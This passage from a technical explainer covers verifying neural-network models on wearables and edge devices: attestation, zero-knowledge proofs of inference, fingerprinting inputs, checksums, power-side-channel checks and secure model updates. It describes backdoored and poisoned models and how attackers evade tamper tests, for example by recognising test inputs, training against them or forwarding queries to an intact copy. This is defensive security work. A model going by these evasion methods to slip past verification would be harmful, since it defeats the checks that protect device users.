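| Sign the proof | 230.38 ms | For every answer that needs one |
| Remove the environment | 2.64 ms | Typically once per session |

The same network took 1,160.93 milliseconds in the normal world without this protection, so VECODI added 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, excluding the time to sign the proof. Kiri and colleagues argue that any system with comparable guarantees would also have to sign its answers, so excluding signing time is fair when comparing secure designs. But for a watch that currently signs nothing, adding signed proofs would make each answer take about 20% longer.

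Turning off interrupts for more than a second could be a bigger problem on a wearable. A heart sensor that takes 250 readings a second would take about 290 during one run, and other hardware would have to store them. The researchers suggest an extension that would allow interrupts, but they haven't built it.

VECODI adds 1,523 lines of code to the secure world, compared with 34,865 for a version that runs the whole network there. The paper reports this as a 95.64% smaller trusted computing base. The reduction protects the keys and other services in the secure world from bugs in the neural-network library. However, the library is still part of the trusted computing base for the guarantee that the model's answer is correct, because the answer depends on it. The researchers acknowledge that a flaw in the inference program could defeat that guarantee.

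The researchers tested VECODI with only the last three layers of the model encrypted, about half of it by size, and the rest readable in storage. The integrity check covers both the encrypted and the readable layers. Zhang and colleagues have shown how much an attacker can do with exposed layers like these when the developer built the model from a public one. VECODI can also encrypt the whole model, but the paper gives no measurements for this.

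The researchers also tried to read the protected memory, overwrite the program, repeat an old request, exceed the limit and substitute another model. The device blocked all five attempts. Each attack was tested only once, so the results show that the checks work in the expected cases, but the checks could still have flaws. For example, the published pseudocode hashes the program before locking its memory and doesn't turn off interrupts while doing so. If other software could interrupt before the memory is locked, it might change the program after the check. Locking the memory first should prevent this.

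VECODI protects against an owner who copies the device's storage, but its guarantees don't cover side channels, fault injection, changes to the hardware or attacks that only stop the device from working. They therefore don't cover an attack by an insurance customer who uses a voltage-glitching kit.

### Can this be shown without trusting the hardware?

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone show that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. For a neural network, these can be the weights, the input or both. The guarantee comes from mathematics, so the verifier doesn't have to trust the chip that did the calculation.

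The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like a hash: it fixes the weights without revealing them. They then rewrite the network as a set of equations. Take a neuron with two inputs, followed by ReLU. Its output *y* is correct if

*s* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b*,

*y*(*y* − *s*) = 0, *y* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ *s*.

With weights 3 and −2, inputs 2 and 1, and a bias of 1, *s* is 5. The correct output *y* is also 5, which satisfies *y* × (*y* − *s*) = 0. A claimed output of 4 fails this equation, because 4 × (4 − 5) = −4. A claimed output of 0 satisfies it but breaks the rule that *y* must be at least *s*.

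Describing a whole network's computation can take millions of equations. In a common type of proof system, the prover combines them into polynomials that match only if every equation holds. The verifier can then compare the polynomials at a random point instead of checking every equation. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* points. If *d* is 2²⁰ (about a million) and the verifier chooses from 2²⁵⁴ points, a false proof passes with a probability of at most 2⁻²³⁴.

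The equations use whole numbers, so developers have to quantize the network. Functions such as exponentials are awkward to express this way, so developers often replace them with lookup tables that introduce small errors.

Checking a proof is fast, but producing one takes far more work than running the model. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove an inference by a 13-billion-weight language model in under 15 minutes on a data-centre graphics chip. If proving time is proportional to the number of weights, a proof for the 2-billion-weight model from the smart-glasses demonstration would take up to about two minutes on the same kind of hardware.

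*ZK-SenseLM* (Akgul, Eplik and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a much smaller model that interprets Wi-Fi signals. People change these signals as they move and breathe, so the model can tell whether someone is in a room, what they are doing and how fast they are breathing. It has 12 to 25 million weights in its main part and normally analyses about a quarter of a second of signal at a time.

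The proof fixes the features the model extracted from the signal and ties the result to a registered model and confidence threshold. It includes the time and a random number so that nobody can reuse an old proof. It also shows that the reported action, such as raising an alarm, follows from the model's output. The researchers tried lowering the threshold, installing an older model and resending old results, and the verifier rejected all three.

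The reported proving times range from 5.1 to 18.5 milliseconds per stretch of signal, and checking takes about 1 millisecond. Each proof is 15 to 32 KB. The shorter proving times come from combining eight stretches into one proof and using a more powerful computer nearby. A laptop produced its own proofs, but the nearby computer produced them for the two smaller devices in the test, a Jetson and a Raspberry Pi.

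These figures need independent confirmation. The method section of the same preprint gives proof times for such short signals of under a second to a few seconds on a modest nearby computer, which could be more than a hundred times as long. *zkLLM*'s rate also suggests roughly one or two seconds for a model this size, although the two systems use different methods and the comparison is rough.

Akgul and colleagues also assume a weaker adversary than one would expect. They assume that the device or nearby computer producing the proof is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the procedure but may try to learn secrets, but the insurer wants a proof because the customer might not follow the procedure.

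In the paper's description, the device sends the nearby computer only a compressed set of features. If that computer produces the proof, it can't prove that the features came from the original signal unless it also receives the signal or the device proves that step itself.

A zero-knowledge proof can hide a model's weights from the verifier, but whoever produces the proof needs them. If a watch generates the proof in ordinary memory, its owner can read the weights there and steal the model, even if the proof system is perfect.

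Proofs of correct execution take too much memory to produce on the smallest devices. Those in ZK-SenseLM took about 1 GB, roughly 4,000 times as much as the VECODI board has. On such a board, only a signature from a root of trust is practical, although it requires the verifier to trust the hardware.

### What none of these proofs cover

A model that was bad when the developer signed it still passes every check. If a developer signs a model with a quantization backdoor, for example, a watch can attest that the model is installed and prove that the model ran correctly. The Coalition for Secure AI notes that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. It recommends adding signed claims about how the developer made the model and how the model scored on tests. These claims can help investigators trace a fault later, but a good test score doesn't rule out a backdoor.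 An old version with a known flaw also still has a valid signature, so the device will accept it unless it has a way to reject old versions.

*False sensor input* can lead to a wrong answer with a valid proof. VECODI shows that the approved program read its data from the expected connection, but not that the data describe something real. In the camera demonstration, images reached the board over a simple serial connection, so someone could attach another device and send images of their choice. An insurance customer could cheat even more easily by strapping the watch to a dog. The verifier never sees the raw data, so it can't notice that the movements look wrong. Sending the data would help, but the customer would lose the privacy that running the model on the watch was supposed to provide.

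*A broken root of trust* lets an attacker forge attestations and signed results. Someone who extracts a watch's secret key can attest to software the watch doesn't have and sign results its model never produced. If every watch has its own key, a stolen key affects only one customer, but a flaw in the chip's permanent boot code could affect every watch of that type. The verifier can then refuse reports from the affected chips, but it would also reject reports from honest customers. A zero-knowledge proof of the calculation would remain valid because it doesn't depend on the key, but the insurer would no longer have reason to believe that the input came from the watch's sensors.

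## Detecting changes from a model's answers, memory and power use

A hospital that licenses a heart monitor may have no right to read its model file, so it can't compare the file's hash with the developer's. An insurer may have little reason to trust a signed report from a watch whose chip has a known flaw. Both can still send the model chosen inputs and check its answers, and the hospital can also measure how much power the monitor uses. The manufacturer can have the device keep checking the weights in memory, where a hash check at load time can't protect them.

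### Inputs that react to a changed weight

Ordinary inputs rarely expose a backdoor, because a backdoored model answers most of them correctly. *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2019) showed how to make better test inputs, called sensitive samples.

Let *f*(*W*, *x*) be the outputs of a model with weights *W* for an input *x*. If an attacker changes the weights by a small amount Δ*w*, the outputs change by roughly

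Δ*f* ≈ (∂*f*/∂*W*) Δ*w*.

The defender doesn't know Δ*w* in advance, but can choose an *x* for which the derivative is large, so that many different changes would have a visible effect. The method therefore maximises

*S*(*x*) = ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖²,

which is the sum of the squared derivatives of every output with respect to every weight of interest.

For example, a model that computes the score 2*x*₁ − *x*₂ has weights 2 and −1. The derivative of the score with respect to each weight is the input it multiplies, *x*₁ or *x*₂, so *S* = *x*₁² + *x*₂². If an attacker raises the first weight from 2 to 2.1, the score for the input (1, 1), where *S* is 2, rises from 1 to 1.1. The score for (5, 9), where *S* is 106, rises from 1 to 1.5.

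In this small model, larger inputs make a changed weight easier to see. In a deep network, a program has to search for sensitive inputs. It starts with an ordinary picture, calculates how *S* depends on each pixel, and shifts the pixels slightly in the direction that increases *S*. It repeats this up to 1,000 times, but stops before the picture differs too much from the original. Generating each test input took 3.2 seconds on a server. He and colleagues considered only the weights of the last layer, because all the attacks they studied changed that layer.

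A single test image can still miss a change. If a neuron outputs zero for that image, changing the weights connected to it has no effect on the answer. The researchers therefore generated 500 candidate images, picked the one that activated the most neurons, and then repeatedly added the one that activated the most neurons not yet covered.

The table shows how often their selection missed an altered model that returned only its top label.

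| Altered model | 1 test input | 2 | 3 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition with a backdoor | 5.93% | 0.22% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Traffic signs, trained to misread stop signs | 12.26% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0.00% |
| Traffic signs, trained to read "stop" as a speed limit | 2.20% | 0.01% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Image classifier, compressed | 48.93% | 15.56% | 4.72% | 0.04% |

The paper's reported detection rate of over 99.95% thus requires three inputs for the backdoor and the misread signs, and eight for compression. The eight-input figure may be too optimistic, since another table in the paper lists 18 inputs as necessary to reduce the miss rate for compression to 0.1%. The researchers repeated each test 10,000 times with different inputs, but they describe only one altered model per attack, so the results don't show how much detection varies between backdoors.

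Tampering is easier to detect when a model gives more detailed answers. When the face-recognition model returned its top three labels, or its scores to two decimal places, a single test input revealed the backdoor every time.

He and colleagues also guarantee no false positives, reasoning that an intact model always gives the same answer to the same input. They designed the method for models in the cloud, and this assumption is less reliable for a model that runs on many kinds of device.

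### Inputs on the edge between two answers

Most changes in a model's score don't show in its label. Suppose the small model above answers "normal" when its score is positive and "irregular" otherwise. After the attacker's change, (1, 1) and (5, 9) are still labeled "normal", but the score for (5, 10.2) rises from −0.2 to 0.3, so its label changes from "irregular" to "normal". This input lies close to a decision boundary, where the model's answer switches from one label to another, and later methods search for such inputs directly.

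*TamperNN* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares three ways of making test inputs intended for models on embedded devices. The first adds small random numbers to the model's weights and keeps the pictures whose labels change. The second alters ordinary pictures just enough to change their labels. The third generates pictures of random black and white pixels, which requires no knowledge of the model.

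The experiments used three networks that read handwritten digits and tested four kinds of change: quantizing the networks, retraining them on a few new pictures, removing small weights and adding a watermark. Ordinary pictures exposed each change less than 2% of the time, while the best test inputs did so 86% of the time in one case. A backdoor in another network changed the labels of about 45% of the random-pixel pictures, compared with 5% of ordinary ones.

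*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) makes its test inputs without the model's weights or architecture. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a short code and reconstructs the picture from it. PublicCheck changes the code a little at a time until the model gives the reconstructed picture a different label, then generates more pictures from similar codes. The paper proposes that a trusted third party generate fresh inputs for every customer, so that an attacker can't prepare for them.

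Five test inputs detected every altered model in the main tests, which covered three backdoor attacks and pruning. Ordinary pictures detected the backdoors only 10% to 20% of the time. The paper reports generating a test input in about a second, compared with 369 seconds for a sensitive sample, but this was at a faster setting that needs nine inputs for full detection. At the setting that needs five, generating a high-resolution face test image took about nine seconds.

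Bai, He and colleagues (2024), in *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models*, look for places where more than two answers meet. Their method, IBSF, picks *K* possible answers and adjusts a picture to maximise

*H* = −Σ *y*ᵢ log *y*ᵢ,

where *y*ᵢ is the probability the model gives to answer *i*. If all *K* are equally likely, *H* equals log *K*, which is 0.69 for two answers and 2.30 for ten. An input balanced between ten answers can tip in more directions than one balanced between two. Against an attack that made an image classifier misread individual pictures, a single test input succeeded 35.7% of the time with *K* = 2 and 65.2% with *K* = 10.

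The paper also tries to prove that a larger *K* makes inputs more sensitive, but its proof shows only that the model's predictions for these inputs are uncertain. The proof assumes that tampering is equally likely to shift the boundary in any direction, and finds that the expected sensitivity then equals *H*. But it measures sensitivity by cross-entropy, which also equals *H* when nobody has changed the model. The experiments are more convincing, because they cover ten altered models for each type of tampering on three sets of images. With a large enough *K*, five test inputs detected every altered model, while sensitive samples and PublicCheck missed some of the subtler changes.

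| Method | Access needed to make test inputs | Output needed | Test inputs used | Changes tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive samples | Weights | Label; scores help | 3 to 8 | Backdoor, two kinds of poisoning, compression |
| TamperNN | None, or the weights, depending on the variant | Label | 100 in most tests; 10 suggested for the backdoor | Quantization, retraining, removal of small weights, watermarking, backdoor |
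| PublicCheck | Queries and some sample data | Label | 5 | Three backdoors, pruning |
| IBSF | Weights | Label | 5 | Two backdoors, bit flips, compression, two attacks on individual pictures |

All of these tests used image classifiers. A language model that generates text partly at random can give different answers to the same prompt even when it is intact, so a verifier would have to turn off the randomness or compare many answers.

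### How queries add up

If each test input independently reveals a change with probability *p*, then *s* of them reveal it with probability

*c* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ˢ.

If each input independently has a probability *p* = 0.3 of revealing a change, ten inputs detect it with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97, and thirteen with probability 0.99. With *p* = 0.01, reaching 0.99 takes 459 inputs. Sending a device hundreds of odd queries is slow and may alert the attacker, which is why Le Merrer and Trédan put so much effort into finding sensitive inputs.

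Real test inputs aren't independent. If they all lie near the same part of the decision boundary, they tend to miss the same changes, and adding more helps less than the formula predicts. Inputs chosen to complement each other can do better. In the 2019 tests of sensitive samples, a single input failed 12.26% of the time to detect the change that made the model misread stop signs. Two independent inputs would both miss it 1.5% of the time, but the chosen pair missed it only 0.04% of the time.

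Some changes are too small to find this way. When Le Merrer and Trédan removed only the smallest weights from a network, its accuracy on 10,000 pictures stayed the same. When they slightly raised the size cutoff for removing weights, accuracy fell by about 0.02 percentage points, but the network's answers to their test inputs did not change.

A backdoor in a separate branch may be equally hard to find, but is far more dangerous. Unless DeepPayload's detector reacts, the altered model gives the same answer as the original, even at a decision boundary. None of the four studies tested this kind of attack. DeepPayload's detector lowered the models' accuracy by about one percentage point, which suggests it mistakenly reacts to roughly one ordinary picture in a hundred. At that rate, ten queries would expose the backdoor less than 10% of the time.

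### Checking the weights in memory

Software on the device can check the weights directly for changes instead of inferring them from the model's answers. Hashing a large model before every answer takes too long, but the device can compute a simpler checksum over small groups of weights while the model runs.

Suppose the device divides its 8-bit weights into groups of 512 and stores the last eight bits of each group's sum. Flipping one bit changes the sum by a power of two from 1 to 128, so the sum no longer matches the stored value and the check catches any one-bit change. But flipping the top bits of two weights in the same group changes the sum by −256, 0 or 256, which leaves its last eight bits the same. An attacker who knows the groups can choose such a pair to evade the check.

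A longer checksum catches pairs of changes that shift the sum in the same direction, and keeping the groups secret makes it harder for an attacker to choose pairs that cancel. RADAR, a 2021 design, builds each group from weights scattered across a layer. If an attacker alters two weights in a layer of a million without knowing the groups, the chance that both fall in the same group of 512 is about 1 in 2,000. HASHTAG, from the same year, computes hashes only for the layers where flipped bits would do the most damage.

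Storing a two-byte checksum for every 512-byte group of weights adds 0.4% to the model's size. Checking them takes one extra addition per weight, which matters little in an image network that reuses each weight across many parts of a picture, but matters more in a language model, which uses most weights only once per token. Glasses could instead check 1% of the groups with each token. At the 15.36 tokens a second in the Qualcomm and PrismML demonstration, checking the whole model would take about 6.5 seconds, so a flipped bit could affect some answers before the device detected it. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) lists slower inference and the need for extra hardware as RADAR's drawbacks.

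Simple sums work best against Rowhammer and other fault attacks, because these attackers can't write whatever values they like to memory. Someone with full control of the memory can raise one weight by 5 and lower another in the same group by 5, leaving the sum unchanged. A cryptographic hash would catch this unless the attacker could also replace the stored hash.

A fragile watermark is hidden in a model's weights and designed to break when they change, unlike an ownership watermark, which has to survive changes. In a method that Guan and colleagues published in 2020, the developer hides the model's hash in weights that have little effect on accuracy. A verifier can then extract the hash, restore the original weights and check that the hash matches them. This shows whether the model has changed, but not where. Botta and colleagues' NeuNAC marks blocks of weights separately, so it can show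 which block changed, although Gao and colleagues say that it can't detect every change.

A fragile watermark is stored in the weights themselves, so editing a comment in the model file changes the file's hash but not the watermark. However, the watermark takes up space in the weights. One method in the survey stores 20 bits of information in each 32-bit weight, then needs compute-intensive training to recover the lost accuracy. An 8-bit weight has far less room, and a ternary weight has none to spare. Small errors from the watermark can also grow from layer to layer in a deep network. For a heavily quantized model on a wearable, a checksum stored separately in protected memory seems better because it doesn't affect accuracy.

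### Measuring power use

Altered weights slightly change a chip's power use, so the side channels that help thieves copy a model can also help defenders detect changes to it. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses this effect to check models on microcontrollers without access to the weights or help from the developer.

The researchers measured the voltage across a small resistor in the chip's power supply. Before the device went into use, they ran the intact model 500 times on the same input and recorded each run. They then filtered out most of the noise by keeping only signals close to 225 kHz, the frequency at which this chip's computation showed up most clearly. They chose one recording at random as the template and calculated how closely each of the other 499 matched it, which showed how much recordings of an intact model normally vary.

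To check the device later, they ran the same input five times, filtered the recordings and compared them with the template. A Mann–Whitney test then determined whether the five new similarity values were unusually low or high. It ranks the new values together with the 499 old ones and computes

*U* = *n*₁*n*₂ + *n*₁(*n*₁ + 1)/2 − *R*,

where *n*₁ is 5, *n*₂ is 499 and *R* is the sum of the new values' ranks. If the new values are the five lowest, *R* is 15 and *U* reaches its maximum of 2,495. With an intact model, random variation would put all five at the bottom only about once in 266 billion checks. Michscan raises an alarm if the probability of such a result is below 1 in 100,000.

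The researchers tested Michscan on an STM32F303RC microcontroller with four small models that recognised spoken words or images. They made 1,200 altered versions using backdoors, retraining of the last layer, and an attack that changed four weights. With five power recordings per check, Michscan flagged all 1,200 altered models and none of the 400 intact cases. In a separate test on one of the networks, it also detected changes to a single bit.

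The results with three recordings are much harder to explain. Paul and Zuzak report that Michscan flagged 568 of the 1,200 altered models (47%) and 205 of the 400 intact ones (51%), which is no better than guessing. They point out that the Mann–Whitney test requires at least five values. Too few values should make Michscan miss more changes but shouldn't cause so many false alarms, since the threshold is meant to limit these to 1 in 100,000 regardless of the number of recordings. The sudden jump from guessing to perfect detection needs independent confirmation.

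Michscan could detect some attacks that the other methods miss. DeepPayload's extra branch runs on every input, so it should change the power use even when the answers stay the same. A checksum over the original weights would miss the branch, which leaves those weights unchanged. But a watch would need a suitable sensor in its power supply, and nobody has yet shown that the method works on a phone chip, where many programs run at once.

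### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker who recognises a test input can answer it correctly while giving other users wrong answers. Wang and colleagues tested whether test inputs could be recognised by using an autoencoder, a program that tried to reconstruct each picture, and flagging those with large errors. This method caught over 91% of test inputs made by changing individual pixels, but less than 2.3% of PublicCheck's. The comparison favours PublicCheck because its pictures also come from an autoencoder, which makes them easy for another autoencoder to reconstruct. Bai and colleagues found PublicCheck's pictures more noticeable to people, citing one with distortion around a wolf's eye.

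On a wearable, the way an input arrives may reveal that it is a test, even if the input itself looks natural. A photograph of a traffic sign that arrives over the network while smart glasses are in a drawer is probably a test. Showing the picture to the camera would look more natural, but changes in light and angle would move an input off the decision boundary it was designed to sit on.

The attacker can also train the altered model to pass these tests. In the original study of sensitive samples, retraining the model on similar test inputs made tampering easier to detect. Wang and colleagues found the opposite. After training on 1,000 examples per class, an altered model passed more than 80% of the sensitive samples. Their attacker had the correct labels and many examples, so a defender should plan for this result. The training had little effect on PublicCheck's own inputs, of which less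 than 2% stopped working. When Bai and colleagues let an attacker train on 1,000 leaked IBSF inputs, the model learned to pass all of them, but detection with new inputs fell by only about 10%. Test inputs should therefore be kept secret and used only once.

Forwarding is harder to prevent. An attacker can keep an intact copy of the model, send it every query from the verifier, and use the altered model for the wearer. The verifier then sees only genuine answers, however good the test inputs are. The 1-bit model from the smart-glasses demonstration used 0.43 GB, so two copies would fit in the 2 GB of memory on new glasses. If the intact copy is on a paired phone, a strict time limit might reveal the delay, but it would also flag people with slow connections.

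Michscan may be vulnerable to the same trick because it uses the same input for every check. An attacker who has identified that input could run the intact model whenever it appears. Paul and Zuzak suggest measuring only the last layer to save effort, but the recording might then miss the step that switches models. They assume that a microcontroller can't run several applications at once, but a second set of weights takes only storage. They did not test an attacker who knows the method. Using many inputs would help, though at one second per run, each new input would add more than eight minutes of recording for every device.

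An attacker may also leave the model unchanged and falsify its answers. *CheckNet* (Comiter, Teerapittayanon and Kung, 2019) retrains the last layer of a ten-class model to have 100 outputs. Thirty secret, overlapping sets of ten outputs each give an answer. The verifier takes a majority vote and rejects the result if too few sets agree. An attacker who doesn't know the sets can't easily change enough of them. A second check prevents an attacker from reusing the answer to another input. A small network predicts a short code from the input, and the check compares it with a code calculated from the output.

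Comiter and colleagues measured how well these checks separate false answers from honest ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The checks scored 0.98 to 0.99 for random answers and 0.95 to 0.97 for altered ones, but only 0.87 to 0.88 for old answers sent again. The verifier also needs the original input, so an insurer would have to collect the customer's movement data. A signed proof of execution with a counter, such as VECODI's, blocks old answers without this loss of privacy, but it relies on trustworthy hardware.

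Checksums are easy to defeat if they run in the normal world. An attacker with the operating system's privileges can delete the check, make it always report success, or replace the stored values. Putting the check and its values in the secure world prevents this, provided the secure world can also read the memory the accelerator uses. Software on the main processor can't switch off a separate chip that measures power, which is an advantage if the secure world also has a flaw.

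### When an intact model fails the test

An authorised update changes the weights, so the verifier needs new expected answers and checksums, and has to know which version each device is running. Otherwise a watch that updates a day late looks tampered with. Michscan also needs a new template for each device after every update. A factory might manage this for a hundred sensors, but it is unrealistic for a million watches already in use.

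Personalisation can also cause false alarms. If a watch keeps adjusting its model to the wearer, its answers near a decision boundary will gradually change. Le Merrer and Trédan count even retraining on 300 pictures as an attack, and sensitive samples react most to changes in the last layer, which is a natural place to personalise a model. A developer can avoid most false alarms by storing the personal weights separately and checking only the fixed ones, but then an attacker may hide a change among the personal weights. Gao and colleagues describe a "semi-fragile" watermark that tolerates pruning but breaks when someone adds a backdoor, though they note that it is hard to separate harmless from malicious changes correctly in every situation.

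The same model can also give slightly different results on different chips. Computers round decimal numbers after each step, so the order of the steps matters. With standard 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. An NPU may add up a layer's products in a different order from the main processor. The difference is usually tiny, but the best test inputs are those where a tiny difference changes the label. Developers should therefore record the expected answers using the same type of chip and the same software as the device. Whole-number arithmetic reduces the problem, though chips may still differ in how they round the final result of each layer.

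Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that temperature, other active components and failing hardware can also shift power measurements, and that Michscan can't tell these shifts from an attack. They collected their templates in a controlled setting, but a watch may go from warm to freezing conditions within minutes, and its battery and circuits age over the years. The paper reports no tests at different temperatures or over long periods. Separate templates for different conditions might help, but each would require more recordings and make it easier for an attack to go undetected.

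Even rare false alarms add up across many devices. If a maker checks a million watches every day and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 100,000, about ten owners a day will get a false warning. A test with no false alarms in 400 cases can't establish a rate that low, because a true rate of up to about 0.75%, or 7,500 false alarms a day, could produce the same result. A sensible first response to an alarm is to reload the model from a verified file and repeat the test. If the device then passes, the problem may have been a flipped bit in memory or a temporary disturbance. If it still fails, the maker can check the software, the expected answers and the hardware before concluding that someone has tampered with the model.

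## Replacing a compromised model safely

If the heart-rhythm model on a watch still fails its test after the maker has reloaded it and ruled out faulty hardware, someone has probably tampered with the software around the model, or with the model file before the developer signed it. The maker then has to repair this watch, and perhaps a million others, while people are wearing them.

### From the alarm to a safe fallback

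Before changing anything else, the maker should copy the model, the software and the logs from at least one affected watch, because reinstalling can destroy evidence of how the attacker got in. It can then request attestations from the other watches and compare the hashes. If only one watch has a wrong hash, its owner or malicious software probably changed the model on that watch. If thousands have the same wrong hash, the attacker probably went through something the watches share, such as a companion app or a download server. If all the hashes match the developer's reference values, the attacker may have altered the model before it was signed, or changed code that the attestation doesn't measure.

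Meanwhile, the maker has to limit the harm. It could switch the model off, which would be a minor nuisance for a feature that counts swimming strokes but dangerous for a heart monitor. Because a backdoor acts only when its trigger is present, switching the model off could take warnings away from far more people than the attacker could reach. The IETF's *A Manifest Information Model for Firmware Updates in Internet of Things* describes a similar danger in updates that remove a feature. If an owner has built a safety-critical system around that feature, the update can make the whole system unsafe, even if the manufacturer never intended that use.

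Manufacturers should build a fallback into the watch before it ships. For example, a fixed rule could warn the wearer when their resting pulse stays above 120 or below 40 for ten minutes. This rule would miss many irregular rhythms, but it has no weights to alter and is small enough to run in the secure world. The watch should also tell the wearer that the full function is off, because someone who believes it is still checking their heart rhythm may ignore symptoms.

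### Why a clean file is not enough

An attacker who controls the loader, the code that reads the model file, can make it accept a clean file, report success and keep running the altered model. Thistle, which sells update software for edge devices, publishes a loader with this weakness. It runs a separate program to check the model's signature and aborts the application if the check fails. The check runs in ordinary application code, which an attacker with enough privileges can edit, so it does not provide the guarantee Thistle claims, that a device never loads a tampered model. The machine-learning framework also reads the file again after the check, so an attacker could swap the file in between. On a medical device, aborting the application would also switch off the health function unless the maker had provided a fallback.

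The maker has to repair the boot software first, then the operating system, then the loader and the code that prepares the inputs, and only then the model. If the flaw is in the chip's permanent boot code, the maker may have to replace the device.

A stolen signing key causes a different problem, because the attacker can follow every clean release with a malicious one that has a higher version number. Keeping the key in a hardware security module, a device designed never to reveal it, doesn't fully prevent this. According to the IETF document, an attacker who takes over the server connected to such a module can have it sign malicious updates without seeing the key. The maker has to secure that server and replace the exposed keys before releasing the clean model.

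A stolen copy keeps working on the thief's own hardware after the maker replaces the model. If the maker creates the new version by training the old one a little further, the two may be similar enough for the thief to use the copy to find inputs that fool the new model. The maker can refuse online services to devices that report the old version, and a watermark may help the maker recognise the copy in another product.

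### How a small device installs an update

*A Firmware Update Architecture for Internet of Things* (Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2021), from the IETF's Software Updates for Internet of Things (SUIT) working group, describes how small connected devices should receive new software. It calls an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", since whoever controls the update system can run code on every device.

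The architecture separates writing software from releasing it. The author signs the software but can't upload it to the distribution server or start an update. The device operator, which may be the manufacturer, decides when to release it. A service called the status tracker notifies devices of the update and records which have installed it.

The device decides whether to accept an update by reading its manifest, a signed description of the files and how to install them. Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2026), in *A Concise Binary Object Representation (CBOR)-based Serialization Format for the Software Updates*, define the format. It was still a draft in June 2026, although the working group had submitted an earlier draft by Moran, Tschofenig and colleagues (2025) for publication as a proposed standard. An installation takes five steps:

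1. The device verifies the manifest's signature before it acts on anything else in the manifest.
2. It checks that the update is meant for this vendor and type of device.
3. It downloads the files.
4. It installs them.
5. It hashes the installed files and compares the results with the manifest.

The device also compares the manifest's sequence number with the one it has stored and must reject a lower number. At start-up, it verifies the files again before loading and running them.

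The draft calls each updatable part of a device a component. A component can be code, configuration or data, so a manufacturer can update a model separately from the firmware. Components that depend on each other can form a set that the device must update together. Updating them together is useful for a model and its input-processing code, because a mismatch would make even a correctly signed model give bad answers.

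A watch may run out of power halfway through an update. The draft therefore requires that a device be able to resume the installation or safely start it again. The device can do this with a recovery image (a small program that can fetch the update again) or a journal of completed steps. Many devices have two storage slots, usually called A and B. The watch keeps running the software in slot A while it writes the new version to slot B, and switches only after checking the new version. The disadvantage is that a 250 MB model then needs 500 MB of storage.

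### Version 7, version 6 and version 8

Suppose an attacker broke into a developer's build server and planted a backdoor in version 7 of a watch's model before the developer signed it. Version 6 has no backdoor, but researchers have published an input that always makes it answer "normal". The watches have installed version 7, so their counter *c* is 7.

A watch accepts a manifest with sequence number *n* only if

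*n* ≥ *c*.

If the maker sends out version 6 again, the watch rejects it because 6 is less than 7. Version 6 still has a valid signature, so without this rule, anyone who kept a copy could reinstall it and exploit the known flaw. The maker has to fix the flaw, build a clean model on a secured server and sign it as version 8. After installing it, the watch raises *c* to 8 and no longer accepts version 7.

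The rule restricts only the number. If version 6 had been sound, the maker could have signed the same weights again as version 8.

If the watch raises *c* to 8 as soon as it downloads version 8, it can't return to an earlier version if version 8 crashes. Waiting until version 8 has passed a trial run keeps version 7 available as a fallback. That is sensible for an ordinary update, but here falling back to version 7 would bring back the backdoor. Under the draft by Moran and colleagues, a device can fall back to the next most recent valid manifest if its maker's policy allows it, although a TEE may have to refuse to run instead. The maker should therefore exclude version 7 explicitly and have the watch use its fixed pulse rule if version 8 fails.

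A watch that has spent a year in a drawer may still have version 5, with *c* = 5. An attacker who reaches it before the maker does can offer version 7, which has a valid signature and a higher number. The IETF document recommends giving manifests an expiry date, which works only if the device has a trustworthy clock. If the attacker is on the network, the watch can show the expiry date and ask the wearer to confirm, but if the wearer is the attacker, the watch needs to get the time from a trusted server. The last version for a discontinued product should never expire, because no newer one will replace it.

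An attacker with the signing key can also use the counter to block the maker's updates by signing a malicious model as version 1,000,000. Watches that install it will reject version 8, so the maker has to choose a number above 1,000,000. If the attacker uses the highest number the format allows, those watches can't accept any later version.

### Separate keys for separate decisions

The Update Framework limits the damage from a stolen key by dividing the signing work among four roles. Developers began the specification in 2009 after researchers found flaws in popular Linux update tools.

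| Role | What it signs | What a thief with only this role's keys could do |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for each role | Replace all the other keys, then approve any file |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the approved files | Approve a malicious file, but still need current snapshot and timestamp signatures to distribute it |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current lists of approved files | Very little without a new timestamp signature |
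| Timestamp | The hash of the current snapshot, renewed often | Make an outdated release look current |

(The last column follows from the order in which a device checks the signatures.)

A role can require several signatures, for example from any two of three keys held by different people. The timestamp key has to be online because a server uses it automatically, but the specification recommends keeping the keys for the other three roles offline. If a server also signs snapshots automatically, an attacker who controls the server and has stolen enough targets keys could distribute a malicious model.

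To replace a stolen key, the holders of the root keys sign a new list of trusted keys. If the root keys change, the holders of enough old and enough new root keys must sign the list. Suppose a watch trusts list 3 and the current one is list 6. The watch downloads lists 4, 5 and 6 in turn and checks each against the one before it. This lets it catch up after a long time offline without trusting an unverified key.

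A new root list that replaces the timestamp or snapshot keys also lets the device recover from an inflated version number, because the device then deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files, along with the version numbers in them. A separate hardware counter, however, would keep its value.

An attacker can also use a freeze attack, which blocks updates so that the watch keeps an old model. As The Update Framework's *Roles and metadata* explains, every signed metadata file has an expiry date, so the device can detect that its information is out of date. But an expired file doesn't show whether an attacker is blocking the update or the wearer is on a long hike without a signal.

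None of this helps much if an attacker obtains the required number of root keys. The specification calls safe recovery "nearly impossible" in that case and recommends assuming that the attacker has taken over the affected machines. The maker would then need another trusted way to deliver new root keys, such as through a service centre.

### Releasing version 8 in stages

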